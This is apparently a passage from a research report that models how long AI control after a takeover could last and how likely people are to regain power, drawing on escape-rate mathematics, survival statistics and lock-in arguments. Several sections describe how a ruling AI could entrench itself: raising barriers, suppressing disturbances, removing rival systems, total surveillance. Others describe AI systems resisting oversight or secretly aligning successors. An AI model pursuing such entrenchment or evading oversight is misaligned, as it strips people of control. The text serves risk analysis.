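Berglund's *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews the proofs and explains where the exponential comes from. If we divide time into long blocks, the ball gets one attempt to leave in each, with a tiny probability of success p, roughly e^(−2ΔU/σ²). After a failure, the ball rolls back to the floor, and its next attempt doesn't depend on how far it got. The average number of attempts is therefore 1/p. For weak noise, the waiting time also has an exponential distribution.

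A landscape with weak noise therefore behaves like the two-state chain, with a constant escape rate μ equal to one over Kramers' mean wait. The chain takes μ as given, so it doesn't show how sensitive μ is to the barrier and the noise.

### An irreversible change that noise reverses

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies this formula to a change that looks irreversible without noise. The paper models legal doctrine about human oversight of AI, not a takeover, and its numbers don't estimate how long a takeover would last. It is useful because it works out the same equations with and without noise.

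The model describes a market for expert work produced with AI. A provider claims to employ people who could catch the AI's mistakes, but clients can't check this. The provider can back the claim by pledging to pay if the work fails. Because clients can't always prove a failure, the pledge has to exceed the actual loss to be convincing. English courts enforce such a pledge only if it protects a legitimate interest, and in the model that interest exists only if people already expect courts to enforce large pledges. This expectation sustains itself, so there are two stable doctrines, under which courts enforce either the actual loss or four times the loss. The threshold between them is 1.77 times the loss.

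Suppose insurers stop covering AI-related claims, so that providers can back a pledge of only 1.5 times the contract's value. The multiple that people expect courts to enforce falls below the watershed in the third period. Thirty periods after insurers resume coverage, the multiple is 1.00, and without noise it stays there forever. Bauer then adds random shocks that affect many contracts at once, such as a professional body revising its model clauses. The barrier out of the lower doctrine is 0.099. The table below gives the mean waits to reach the watershed, and the chances in its last column are calculated from the exponential distribution.

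| Noise intensity σ | Mean wait in periods | Chance of reaching the watershed within 30 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10^34.7 | practically zero |
| 0.10 | 10^8.9 (about 800 million) | practically zero |
| 0.15 | 10^4.2 (about 16,000) | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 10^2.5 (about 320) | 9% |
| 0.28 | 30 | 63% |

A period is roughly a year, since Bauer proposes to estimate σ from year-on-year changes in contracts. The doctrine can still fall back when it reaches the watershed, so a full return takes about twice as long as getting to that point.

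Whether the legal change can be called irreversible depends on the amount of noise, σ. The mean wait for a return is 10 periods at σ = 0.35 and 30 periods at σ = 0.28. But a mean wait equal to the horizon already implies a 63% chance of return within it, so Bauer also uses a stricter test, which requires that chance to stay below 10%. To meet it, σ must be under about 0.23 for a horizon of 10 periods and 0.20 for a horizon of 30. Nobody has measured σ for this market, and Bauer treats it as a free parameter. The same legal change could therefore be reversible within a generation or practically permanent, depending on where σ falls between 0.1 and 0.3.

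The permissive doctrine has a much higher barrier, 0.647. At σ = 0.20, Kramers' formula gives a mean wait of about 10^14 periods for leaving it, compared with 320 for leaving the other doctrine. In the long run, English law in this model would spend all but roughly a trillionth of its time in the permissive doctrine, even if it began in the other.

The same would hold for a landscape with human control and AI control as its valleys. The wait for an escape from AI control depends on the height of the barrier measured from the AI-control valley, while the long-run share of time spent under AI control depends mostly on which valley is deeper. Two such models could give the same million-year wait for an escape but completely different long-run shares. Less noise lengthens the wait to leave either valley and pushes the deeper valley's share closer to 100%. With no noise, the starting point alone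 determines which valley the system ends up in, so the limits of zero noise and unlimited time can't be swapped here either.

### Models with no chance in them

Some models of AI and human control contain no noise, including one that EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published in 2026. It covers whether people can keep control as AI systems take over the work of building new AI. The model divides this AI labour into a cooperative share and an uncooperative share, which resists oversight and tends to pass this trait on to the systems it builds. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25%. EleutherAI's plain-language companion, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, warns that small perturbations "tip into a full takeover".

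Leakage only turns cooperative labour into uncooperative labour. Labour becomes cooperative again only when people or cooperative AI systems detect misbehaviour and repair it. Uncooperative systems don't help with this, so if they make up 100% of AI labour, only people are left to do it. The model keeps human labour constant while AI labour grows, so the human contribution shrinks towards nothing. Past repairs also cover a shrinking share of the total. The flow back to cooperation therefore falls towards zero, and a fully uncooperative world stays that way.

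An uncooperative share just below 100% can still fall. With the central values and no human labour left, the equations have three steady states, with uncooperative shares of 25%, about 93% and 100%. The middle one is unstable. A world at 90% would drift back towards 25%, though very slowly, and a world at 95% would go on to 100%. If leakage were 15% lower, the middle state would disappear, and even a tiny cooperative remainder would slowly grow back. EleutherAI trusts this part of the model least and says it describes high uncooperative shares poorly, since a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one instead of merely evading it.

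None of this gives an average escape time, because the model is deterministic. Once the parameters and the starting point are fixed, the world either leaves the uncooperative state at a definite time or never does, so there is no yearly chance of escape from which to calculate an average. EleutherAI does sample randomly, and 35% of its sampled runs end with an uncooperative share below 10%. But each run draws its parameters once and keeps them, so the 35% reflects uncertainty about which parameters are right. It doesn't mean that a world above the 10% line has a 35% chance of coming back.

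An appendix varies two of the rates over time, leakage and the uncooperative systems' ability to reproduce themselves. The share of runs that stay below the line then falls from 35% to 27% when the variation is large but light-tailed, and to 20% when extreme values are more common. According to EleutherAI, volatility raises the danger because a good spell adds little safety, while a bad spell risks permanent loss of control. This asymmetry would be weaker if loss of control were reversible, because a good spell might then help to end it.

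Variable rates alone would not allow an exit from a state where exactly 100% of systems are uncooperative. Every route back depends on the cooperative share, which is zero, or on repairs, which have stopped, and zero multiplied by a fluctuating rate is still zero. An exit would need a separate term added to the model, as ε is for human capability. A few uncooperative systems becoming cooperative by accident would be enough.

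Published work that applies landscapes to AI risk can also leave out any return from catastrophe. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) lets a random parameter, such as the computing power used in training, exceed a critical value at which the safe valley disappears. The paper then relates the chance of crossing that value to the chance of very large losses. It covers only the entry into catastrophe and suggests random dynamics as future work.

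### Rare large shocks

Kramers' formula assumes that the pushes are small and Gaussian. Wars, disasters and technical failures can be much larger than everyday variation. Physicists represent such large shocks with Lévy noise, in which large jumps are rare but far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. In its heavy-tailed forms, the chance of a jump larger than a given size falls only as a power of that size.

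Chechkin, Sliusarenko and colleagues, in *Barrier crossing driven by Lévy noise*, simulated a particle in a landscape with two valleys, 100,000 times for each kind of noise. They varied the noise with an index, where 2 is Gaussian and lower values have heavier tails, meaning more frequent large jumps. The particle took an average of 446.5 time units to reach the ridge at an index of 1.5, and 260.8 at 1.0. Kramers' formula gives about 3 × 10^11 for the same landscape and nominal noise strength.

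The wait also grows more slowly as the noise weakens if the noise is heavy-tailed. Chechkin and colleagues found that, under weak heavy-tailed noise, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the noise strength. Making the noise ten times weaker would lengthen the wait of 446.5 units to about 4,500, whereas under Gaussian noise the wait would rise to about 10^109. *The first passage problem for stable linear delay equations* (2019) describes the same contrast in general terms, with exponential growth for small Gaussian noise and polynomial growth for small heavy-tailed noise. Growth is slower under heavy-tailed noise because, as *Lévy Ratchet in a Weak Noise Limit* (2010) puts it, the particle is "thrown out from the well by a single large kick" and no longer has to climb.

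Heavy-tailed noise of this kind has no finite variance, so what counts as "the same strength" as Gaussian noise is partly a matter of convention. Yuan (2025), in *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems*, compares Lévy and Gaussian noise of equal intensity and still finds faster escapes with Lévy noise. In that analysis, the jumps become smaller and more frequent as the noise weakens, and the wait then keeps its exponential form but with a lower effective barrier. Yuan also cites earlier work in which Lévy noise lengthened the average stay in a metastable state, so large shocks don't shorten the wait in every system.

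Bauer considers the same possibility for contract law. The lower doctrine is 0.77 away from the watershed, so a single authoritative revision of that size would cross it. If such revisions arrived once every 50 periods, a figure chosen only for illustration, the mean wait would be at most about 50 periods even at σ = 0.05, instead of 10^34.7. Bauer thinks a deliberate clarification by an appeal court could work this way.

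### A ruler that can change the landscape

Unlike the particle, whose landscape is fixed, a ruling AI could change its own landscape. In Bauer's model at σ = 0.10, a barrier of 0.099 corresponds to a mean wait of 10^8.9 periods and a barrier of 0.291 to one of 10^25.7. An AI that roughly tripled the barrier against its own removal could turn a very long rule into one that no small disturbance would realistically end. It could also suppress the disturbances. Halving σ has the same effect on the exponent as making the barrier four times as high. If the AI kept strengthening its position, the escape rate would fall over time, and an escape might never happen.

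Large shocks are harder to guard against in this way. Whether a single jump crosses the ridge depends on the distance to it and hardly at all on its height. At a tail index of 1.5, a jump twice as large is only about 2.8 times rarer. A ruling AI would therefore gain more from removing the sources of large shocks, such as rival AI systems or its dependence on a few vulnerable sites, than from making every small act of resistance harder. Whether it could remove all of these sources is an empirical question that can't be answered with a landscape model.

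Barriers can also wear down. The review *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) reports that in simple linearised models, the escape rate rises exponentially as a system nears the point where its stable state disappears. A regime that let its defences decay might look secure for a long time and then become easy to escape.

The analogy is also weak because noise in these models has no purpose, whereas people under AI control might try to escape, and the AI might try to stop them. A steady push in one direction tilts the landscape, which lowers or raises the barrier and can have a much larger effect than random shocks. No one knows the shape of the landscape for a world ruled by AI, or whether one number could describe that world's position. We can use Kramers' formula to see how strongly the answer depends on the assumptions, but not to estimate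 μ.

### How fast the wait grows

The table shows how the wait for each exit changes when the small number that makes that exit possible is divided by ten, starting from the example values above.

| Source of the exit | Growth of the wait | Starting example | With the small number ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning from nothing | log(1/ε) | 92 time units at ε = 0.01 | 138 time units |
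| Constant escape rate | 1/μ | 10,000 years at μ = 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| Small Gaussian shocks | exponential in 1/σ² | 320 periods at σ = 0.20 | about 10^215 periods |

Heavy-tailed shocks belong with the second row, because the wait is then roughly the time until a large enough shock arrives. The rows also differ in how precisely a modeller must know the small number. A tenfold error in ε changes the recovery time by about half, while the same error in μ changes the wait tenfold. In Bauer's model, raising σ from 0.10 to 0.11 shortens the wait by a factor of about 30.

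## How long is the expected wait when the escape rate is unknown or falling?

The mean escape time equals 1/μ only if the escape rate μ is constant and known, and neither condition is likely to hold. In Kramers' formula, for instance, a small error in the noise level produces a very large error in the wait, so any estimate of μ would probably span several powers of ten. AI systems that had taken control might also become harder to remove each year they held power. In both cases, the expected escape time can be calculated in several ways. The results can differ a hundredfold, and one of them can be infinite even though escape is likely.

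### Four answers from the same beliefs

Suppose someone believes that μ lies between 0.000001 and 0.01 per year and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. There is then a 25% chance that μ is between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and the same chance for each of the next three tenfold ranges. These rates, like the others below, are illustrations, not estimates. Four reasonable ways of calculating the wait give very different results.

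| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One over the average rate | 920 years | How likely is escape in the coming year? (1 in 920) |
| Median wait | 5,600 years | By when is escape as likely as not to have happened? |
| One over the median rate | 10,000 years | What is the average wait if μ has its middle value? |
| Mean wait | 109,000 years | How many years of AI control lie ahead, averaged over all the possible rates? |

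The top and bottom rows are far apart because the fastest quarter of the possibilities contributes 90% of the average rate, while the slowest quarter contributes 90% of the mean wait. The median wait is shorter than 10,000 years mainly because exponential waits are lopsided. Even if μ were known to be 0.0001, half of all escapes would come within 6,900 years, and a few very long waits would raise the average to 10,000.

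The mean of 109,000 years is not a typical wait, since AI control ends sooner than that in 81% of histories. It depends mostly on the lower end of the range for μ, which is the hardest part to justify. If μ could be as low as one in ten million, the mean would rise to 869,000 years and the median to 17,800 years, while 1 divided by the average rate would rise only to 1,150 years.

Uncertainty about the escape rate μ also lengthens the average wait for secure human control (S). In the chain that includes S, a world under AI control takes an average of 20,100 years to reach S if μ is exactly 0.0001, and 217,000 years if μ is uncertain over the range above.

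### When the mean is infinite

The range above excludes zero. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the absorbing model, in which μ is exactly zero, and keeps the same range for the other 95%. The mean wait is then infinite, because it includes a 5% chance of waiting forever. Even a one-in-a-million chance would make it infinite. The median wait rises only to 7,200 years. It reaches 138,000 years if the absorbing model has a 40% chance, and at 50% or more there is no date by which escape is as likely as not.

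An infinite mean is therefore a poor summary. It is the same for a person who thinks permanent AI control barely possible and for one who is nearly sure of it. Medical statisticians have a better way of describing such beliefs, because they often study groups in which some patients will relapse and others never will. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, use the standard "mixture cure model", in which the share of patients still free of the disease after t years is

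S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t).

Here p is the share who are cured, and S₀(t) is the share of the others who have not relapsed by time t. For AI control, p would be the probability that control is absorbing, and S₀(t) the probability that it lasts at least t years if it is metastable. Reporting p and the median of S₀ is much more informative than reporting an infinite mean.

The mean can be infinite even if nobody gives any probability to a rate of exactly zero. A convenient case is the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for uncertain positive quantities. It has a shape k, where a small k means a wide spread with much of the probability near zero, and here a second parameter θ, measured in years. The average rate is k/θ, and the chance that AI control lasts at least t years is

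S(t) = (θ/(θ+t))^k.

The mean wait is the area under this curve, which equals θ/(k − 1) if k is greater than 1. If k is 1 or less, the curve falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite. In every row of the next table, the average escape rate is 0.001 per year.

| Beliefs about μ | Median wait | Mean wait | Chance that AI control lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 690 years | 1,000 years | practically zero |
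| k = 2, θ = 2,000 | 830 years | 2,000 years | 0.04% |
| k = 1, θ = 1,000 | 1,000 years | infinite | 1.0% |
| k = 0.5, θ = 500 | 1,500 years | infinite | 7.1% |

In the third row, escape is certain eventually and happens within a thousand years in half of all histories, but the mean wait is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* gives a similar result in climate economics. The uncertain quantity there is the rate at which people discount future welfare. If that rate has even an infinitesimal probability of being close to zero, the expected harm from warming approaches infinity.

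### Why an uncertain rate acts like a falling one

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out how uncertain interest rates relate to falling ones. A discount factor is the value today of a dollar paid at a future date. At a constant interest rate r, the discount factor for a payment t years away is e^(−rt). The chance that AI control lasts t years has the same formula, with μ in place of r. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) argued that someone who doesn't know the right rate should average the discount factors, not the rates.

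Using the average escape rate can greatly understate the chance that AI control lasts. Suppose the escape rate μ is either 0.01 or 0.0001 per year, with equal probability. If the true rate were the average, 0.00505, AI control would have an 8% chance of lasting 500 years. The actual chance is 48%, the average of 0.7% under the higher rate and 95.1% under the lower one. Economists have disputed whether to value distant payments by averaging discount factors, but that dispute doesn't apply to escape, because averaging the chances follows from the law of total probability.

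Weitzman calculated an effective rate for each future date from the averaged discount factors. It is a weighted average of the possible rates, and the weight on each rate shrinks as its discount factor shrinks. High rates lose weight fastest, so the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest possible rate, which may be zero. The speed of the fall equals the weighted variance of the rates, so the effective rate falls faster when the possible rates differ more. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the idea to a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if each of them believed in a constant rate, the spread of their answers would make the effective rate decline significantly.

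The effective escape rate is the chance per year that AI control ends, given that it has lasted until then. With μ spread between 0.000001 and 0.01 as before, this rate falls the longer control has lasted, as follows.

| Years without escape | Chance that AI control lasts this long | Effective escape rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.00075 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.00016 |
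| 10,000 | 44% | 0.000025 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 0.000005 |

The escape rate within each possible world stays constant. Worlds with a high rate tend to escape early, so low-rate worlds make up a growing share of those that remain. Engineers see the same effect in machines. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) warns that a mixed fleet of hard drives can appear to have a high early failure rate "that no individual drive has", because the weaker models fail first.

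The cause of a falling rate matters to anyone planning an escape. If the rate falls only because of this sorting, an attempt in year 500 has the same chance in a given world as an attempt in year 5. If AI control really becomes harder to end, an early attempt is far more likely to succeed than a later one.

Distinguishing an unknown constant rate from a falling one requires repeated events in the same system. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how the statistician Frank Proschan did this with aircraft. When he pooled the records of all the planes, the failure rate seemed to decline with time since the last failure. But each plane had failed many times, so he could also examine them individually, and he found that each was consistent with a constant rate of its own. The same check can't be done on a single world that has not yet escaped.

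### A closing window

Now let the escape rate really fall. Suppose that it is 0.01 per year just after a takeover and shrinks by about 2% a year from then on, perhaps because human institutions decay and the AI systems secure their power supply:

μ(t) = 0.01 × e^(−t/50).

Escape is possible at every moment. The chance that it ever happens depends on the rate added up over all time, which here is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The chance of escape is therefore 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. In the other 61% of histories, AI control never ends. Peres, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula*, use the same curve for medical data, where the 61% would be patients who never have the event.

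Worlds that escape do so early, after 44 years on average. A world still under AI control after 100 years has a 6.5% chance of ever escaping, and after 200 years the chance is 0.9%. In this model, AI control is not absorbing, because the exit rate is never zero, and it is not metastable, because most worlds that enter it never leave.

The general rule covers any escape rate that changes over time:

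chance that escape ever comes = 1 − exp(−∫ μ(t) dt),

where the integral runs from the takeover to the end of time. Escape is certain if the integral is infinite and uncertain if it is finite. This is the continuous version of the rule that Shaik and Venkataraman gave for robots. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply it to the survival of civilisation, which is possible only if the total risk over all time is finite. There a rapidly falling rate is the good outcome, whereas for people under AI control it is the bad one.

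A small change in how quickly the risk falls can determine whether civilisation has any chance of surviving forever. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly risk is (1 + t)^(k−2), where k depends on how fast dangerous technology advances. With k = 0.5, the risks add up to 2 and civilisation has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. Once k reaches 1, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, even though the yearly risk still falls towards zero. Escape rates that start at or very near 0.01 show the same sensitivity.

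| Escape rate t years after the takeover | Chance that escape ever comes | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × e^(−t/50) | 39% | none | infinite |
| 0.01 × (50/(50+t))² | 39% | none | infinite |
| 0.01 × 50/(50+t) | 100% | 150 years | infinite |
| 0.01 × e^(−t/50) + 0.000001 | 100% | 193,000 years | 607,000 years |

The last two rows show that the mean wait is a poor guide to a typical history. The third row has an infinite mean, but half of all escapes come within 150 years. The fourth has a finite mean because there is a permanent one-in-a-million chance of escape each year, but its median wait is more than a thousand times longer than the third row's.

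The chance of escape also depends on how quickly the AI systems secure themselves. If they took twice as long, so that the escape rate fell by about 1% a year, the integral of the rate would be 1 and the chance of escape would rise from 39% to 63%. Doubling the initial rate to 0.02 would have the same effect.

The same formula applies to a falling takeover rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds up the monthly hazard of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. In its model, safety research continues while development pauses, and the hazard shrinks by about 8% a month under the paper's illustrative values. Even an endless pause would then carry no more total hazard than 11.6 months at the starting rate.

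The waiting times produced by a closing window can also arise when each regime's escape rate is constant but the rate differs between regimes. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) explains the falling death rate of the young this way. It assumes that each person is born with a random number of hidden "clocks", each of which can cause death at a constant rate. People with more clocks tend to die sooner, so the average number among the survivors falls. Suppose that an AI regime likewise starts with a random number of hidden flaws, Poisson distributed with an average of 0.5, and that each flaw has a 0.02 chance per year of bringing the regime down. The waiting times then have the same distribution as under the closing window. In this version, 61% of regimes have no flaws and are absorbing from the start, while each of the others has the same escape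 rate in year 200 as in year 1. Data on how long AI control lasts before the first escape could not show which version is right, even if they covered thousands of worlds.

### A contested phase and an entrenched phase

A takeover might not immediately lead to a settled regime. Gruetzemacher describes a short, urgent window in which a highly capable AI system already operates independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. After that, the system has backup infrastructure and is much harder to stop. Human dictatorships offer a loose parallel. Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, distinguishes "contested" from "established" dictatorships. In his model, a dictator may try to gain power at the expense of allies, who may threaten a coup to prevent it.

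To represent this, one can split AI control (A) into two states. In the contested phase, people retake control at a rate of 0.2 per year, and the AI systems become entrenched at a rate of 0.3 per year. The phase therefore lasts two years on average and ends in escape with a probability of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

In the other 60% of takeovers, the entrenched phase begins, with an escape rate μ of 0.0001 per year. The mean wait for escape, counted from the takeover, is 2 + 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,002 years. The median is ln(1.2)/0.0001, or about 1,800 years, when the entrenched share of takeovers has fallen from 60% to 50%. Few histories have a wait close to either figure, since most early escapes come within a few years and most later ones after thousands.

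The median wait is very sensitive to the early rates of escape and entrenchment. If these were swapped, so that people retook control at 0.3 per year and the AI systems became entrenched at 0.2, 60% of takeovers would end early. The median would fall from 1,800 years to 3.6 years, while the mean would fall by only a third, to 4,002 years. The chance of early escape, which would rise from 40% to 60%, describes the change better than the median or the mean.

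Uncertainty about the escape rate after entrenchment, μ, raises the mean wait and lowers the median. Suppose the early rates are again 0.2 and 0.3, but μ could be anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.01, spread as before. The mean wait grows from 6,002 years to about 65,000. The median falls from 1,800 years to about 260, because fairly high values of μ are now possible and only a sixth of the entrenched worlds have to escape for half of all worlds to have escaped.

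A single escape rate cannot describe both phases. In the example with μ fixed at 0.0001, the effective escape rate is 0.2 per year at the takeover, 0.0023 after ten years and 0.00012 after twenty. A constant rate is a good approximation after that, but it does not account for the 40% of takeovers that end early.

The early rate also depends on what people do before a takeover. Chin and colleagues think society may be able to recover from a loss of control caused by AI, but only if it already has systems that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. A country that can run its grid and communications without AI has more time to act, which in the model means a higher recovery rate, a lower entrenchment rate, or both.

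### What a long wait could reveal

Suppose AI systems have ruled for T years and nobody has escaped. If the escape rate μ is constant, the chance of this is e^(−μT), which falls to 5% when μT is about 3. The 95% upper bound on μ is therefore about 3/T. After a century without escape, the bound is 0.03 per year, which excludes only mean escape times shorter than about 33 years. After a thousand years, it is 0.003 per year.

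Doctors use the same "rule of three" for side effects they have never observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial without a single case doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. If none of n patients had the side effect, its true probability could still be as high as 3/n. A medical trial can lower this bound by recruiting more patients, but there would be only one world under AI control to observe, so the bound on its escape rate could fall only as more time passed without an escape.

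The bound never excludes μ = 0. A single escape would prove that μ had not been zero, but the absence of escapes is very slow to distinguish zero from a very small rate. If μ is 0.0001 per year, the probability of no escape in T years is e^(−0.0001T), compared with 1 if μ is zero. After a century, the absence of escape therefore favours zero by odds of only 1.01 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 10,000 × ln(20), or about 30,000 years, and about three million years if μ were one in a million.

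Beliefs that cover a range of rates also change slowly. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to μ = 0 and spreads the rest evenly on a log scale between 0.000001 and 0.01. Their probability that μ = 0 should rise to 52% after a century without escape, 59% after a thousand years and 70% after ten thousand.

Cancer researchers face the same problem when they try to tell cured patients from those who will relapse later. According to Silva-Resende and colleagues, a study that ends too early tends to overestimate the share of cured patients, because late relapses look like cures. Strictly, a reliable estimate requires the study to last longer than the longest possible time to relapse. Exponential waiting times have no upper limit, so no finite study would be long enough. Researchers therefore accept a tolerance. One definition that Silva-Resende and colleagues list puts the time of cure at the point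 where a surviving patient has a 95% chance of being cured. If μ = 0 and μ = 0.0001 were equally likely at the start, an AI regime would have to last about 29,400 years before the probability that μ = 0 reached 95%.

All these figures assume a constant rate. If the rate can change, a long wait is even less informative about the future. The closing window above gives a 61.2% chance of no escape in the first 200 years, and so does a constant rate of 0.00245 per year. Two centuries of unbroken AI control would therefore not favour either model. After those two centuries, escape would still be certain under the constant rate, with a mean further wait of about 400 years, but would have a 0.9% chance of ever happening under the closing window.

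Counting failed attempts instead of years doesn't improve the bound. If people tried to retake control ten times a year and failed every time for 30 years, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the chance of success per attempt. At ten attempts a year, the upper bound on μ is 0.1 per year, the same 3/T as before. People would learn more from how the attempts failed, since an uprising that cut power to half the data centres would be evidence of a higher escape rate than one that ended in its first hour.

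## What evidence is there about the escape rate from entrenched AI control?

No AI regime exists to study, and even centuries of watching one would reveal little about its escape rate μ. The available evidence is therefore indirect, mostly engineering arguments about how stable an AI-run regime could be and records of how long human regimes have lasted. Both concern the end of a regime, which is not the same event as people regaining control.

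### Regimes can fall without people returning to power

If a regime means an unbroken period of rule by one AI system or group of systems, the escape rate is the product of two quantities:

μ = (rate at which AI regimes end) × (chance that people regain control when one ends).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI regimes last 1,000 years on average and that people regain control in 1% of cases when one ends. In the other 99%, either another AI system takes over, which leaves the world in AI control (A), or everyone dies, which adds to the extinction rate δ. The escape rate μ is then 0.00001 per year, and the mean escape time is 100,000 years, during which about a hundred AI regimes rule in turn.

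As in the chain with extinction, a longer wait does not necessarily mean a lower chance of ever escaping. If people can die out only when a regime collapses, and 1% of collapses return them to power while 4% kill them all, they have a 20% chance of eventually regaining control, however long each regime lasts. The chance of people regaining power could also shrink from one regime to the next as they lose skills and records. If it started at 1% and halved each time, they would have only about a 2% chance of ever regaining control, even if every AI regime were certain to end.

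### The case for a near-zero rate

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed argument that regimes could become almost unbreakable. They assume that AGI can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that such systems would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that this is likely, and their argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance.

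They begin with the reasons why states have been unstable in the past.

| Source of instability | Historical example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders of communist states changed their predecessors' policies | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents and assassinations |
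| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant regime could keep new inventions from its opponents until there was nothing major left to invent |
| Internal rebellion | Armies launch coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials |

An institution also has to preserve its aims. Human institutions pass their aims on through teaching and writing, which lose detail, whereas an AI regime could store whole minds and consult them about new situations. Digital error correction would protect these records. In the simplest scheme, the regime keeps several copies of each bit, compares them regularly and resets any copy that differs from the majority. An error survives only if most copies of the same bit fail between two checks.

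Adding copies quickly makes such errors far rarer. Suppose a regime preserves a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits) and checks its copies daily, and each copy of a bit has a one in a hundred billion chance of flipping on any given day. With no spare copies, about 80,000 bits would flip every day. With three copies, the first lasting error would occur after about 1,100 years on average, and with five, after 34 trillion years.

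Keeping copies at many distant sites protects against accidents that destroy a whole data centre. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy every copy. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery, or about one in a million per year. They expect the risk to an AI civilisation to be much lower, because pandemics would not affect it and it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if an asteroid or supervolcano darkened the sky for years.

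The remaining threat is deliberate attack, which surveillance could help prevent. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could, if necessary, assign a loyal AI system to watch every person on Earth. They estimate that renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. Watching eight billion people around the clock would then have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But they report that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would drop below $20 trillion within twenty years, and AGI might make the world far richer in the meantime. Total surveillance might therefore be unaffordable for a new regime but become cheap as the regime ages, which is one way the escape rate could fall over time.

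Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve it by letting civilisation stagnate completely. Stability for billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and could involve contact with aliens and physical events that nobody can yet predict. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal, because they cannot rule out every source of drift in the systems' goals.

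We can turn these judgements into a rate. If a regime has a 90% chance of lasting a million years and its risk of ending is constant, that risk is about one in ten million per year. Even if people regained control after half of all collapses, the mean escape time would be about 20 million years.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "Most important century"*, comes to a similar view. He names lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this century could be the most important in history, but still thinks a largely digital society could be stable for billions of years. This is not independent support, since he refers readers to earlier work by Riedel for the details of error correction.

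### Does the argument apply after an AI takeover?

Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave out whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. The institution they describe depends on solving the alignment problem, which means building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. A takeover by misaligned AI would probably mean that people had failed to solve this problem, and the AI in control might not have solved it either.

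*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which a misaligned system wants a more capable successor but cannot be sure the successor will share its goals. To preserve those goals, it must solve the alignment problem in secret. If it judges this too risky, it may flee with its present abilities instead, and people would then face an opponent of roughly human level.

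An AI that has already won power has an easier task. It can copy itself exactly, which no human dictator can do, and it can spend centuries on the problem without competitors. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution needs only human-level systems, which can be slow and inefficient and need only roughly the right goals. But identical copies would not necessarily cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues note that digital copies of a human brain might conflict because each cares about its own happiness. Copies of an AI with similarly self-centred goals would have the same problem.

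The argument is therefore strongest for regimes that people set up deliberately, with loyal AI systems and plenty of time. It is weaker for a misaligned AI that has just seized power, but becomes stronger if that AI survives long enough to learn how to build reliable successors.

### How short-lived control could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill calls that possibility "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on, without ever having to solve the whole problem of permanence at once.

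Whether MacAskill's argument works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. Suppose each stage is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each one. It then has a 42% chance of completing the 17 stages needed to pass a million years, but it is still certain to fail eventually. If the 5% risk of failure instead halved at every stage, the regime would have a 90% chance of never ending. The argument therefore supports an escape rate that falls over time, but it does not by itself show that the rate falls fast enough to make AI control permanent.

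MacAskill also discusses defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, until new weapons overcame them. If defenders still had the advantage once there was nothing important left to invent, the balance of power at that time could last indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen if star systems are easy to defend, because whoever settled them first could keep them.

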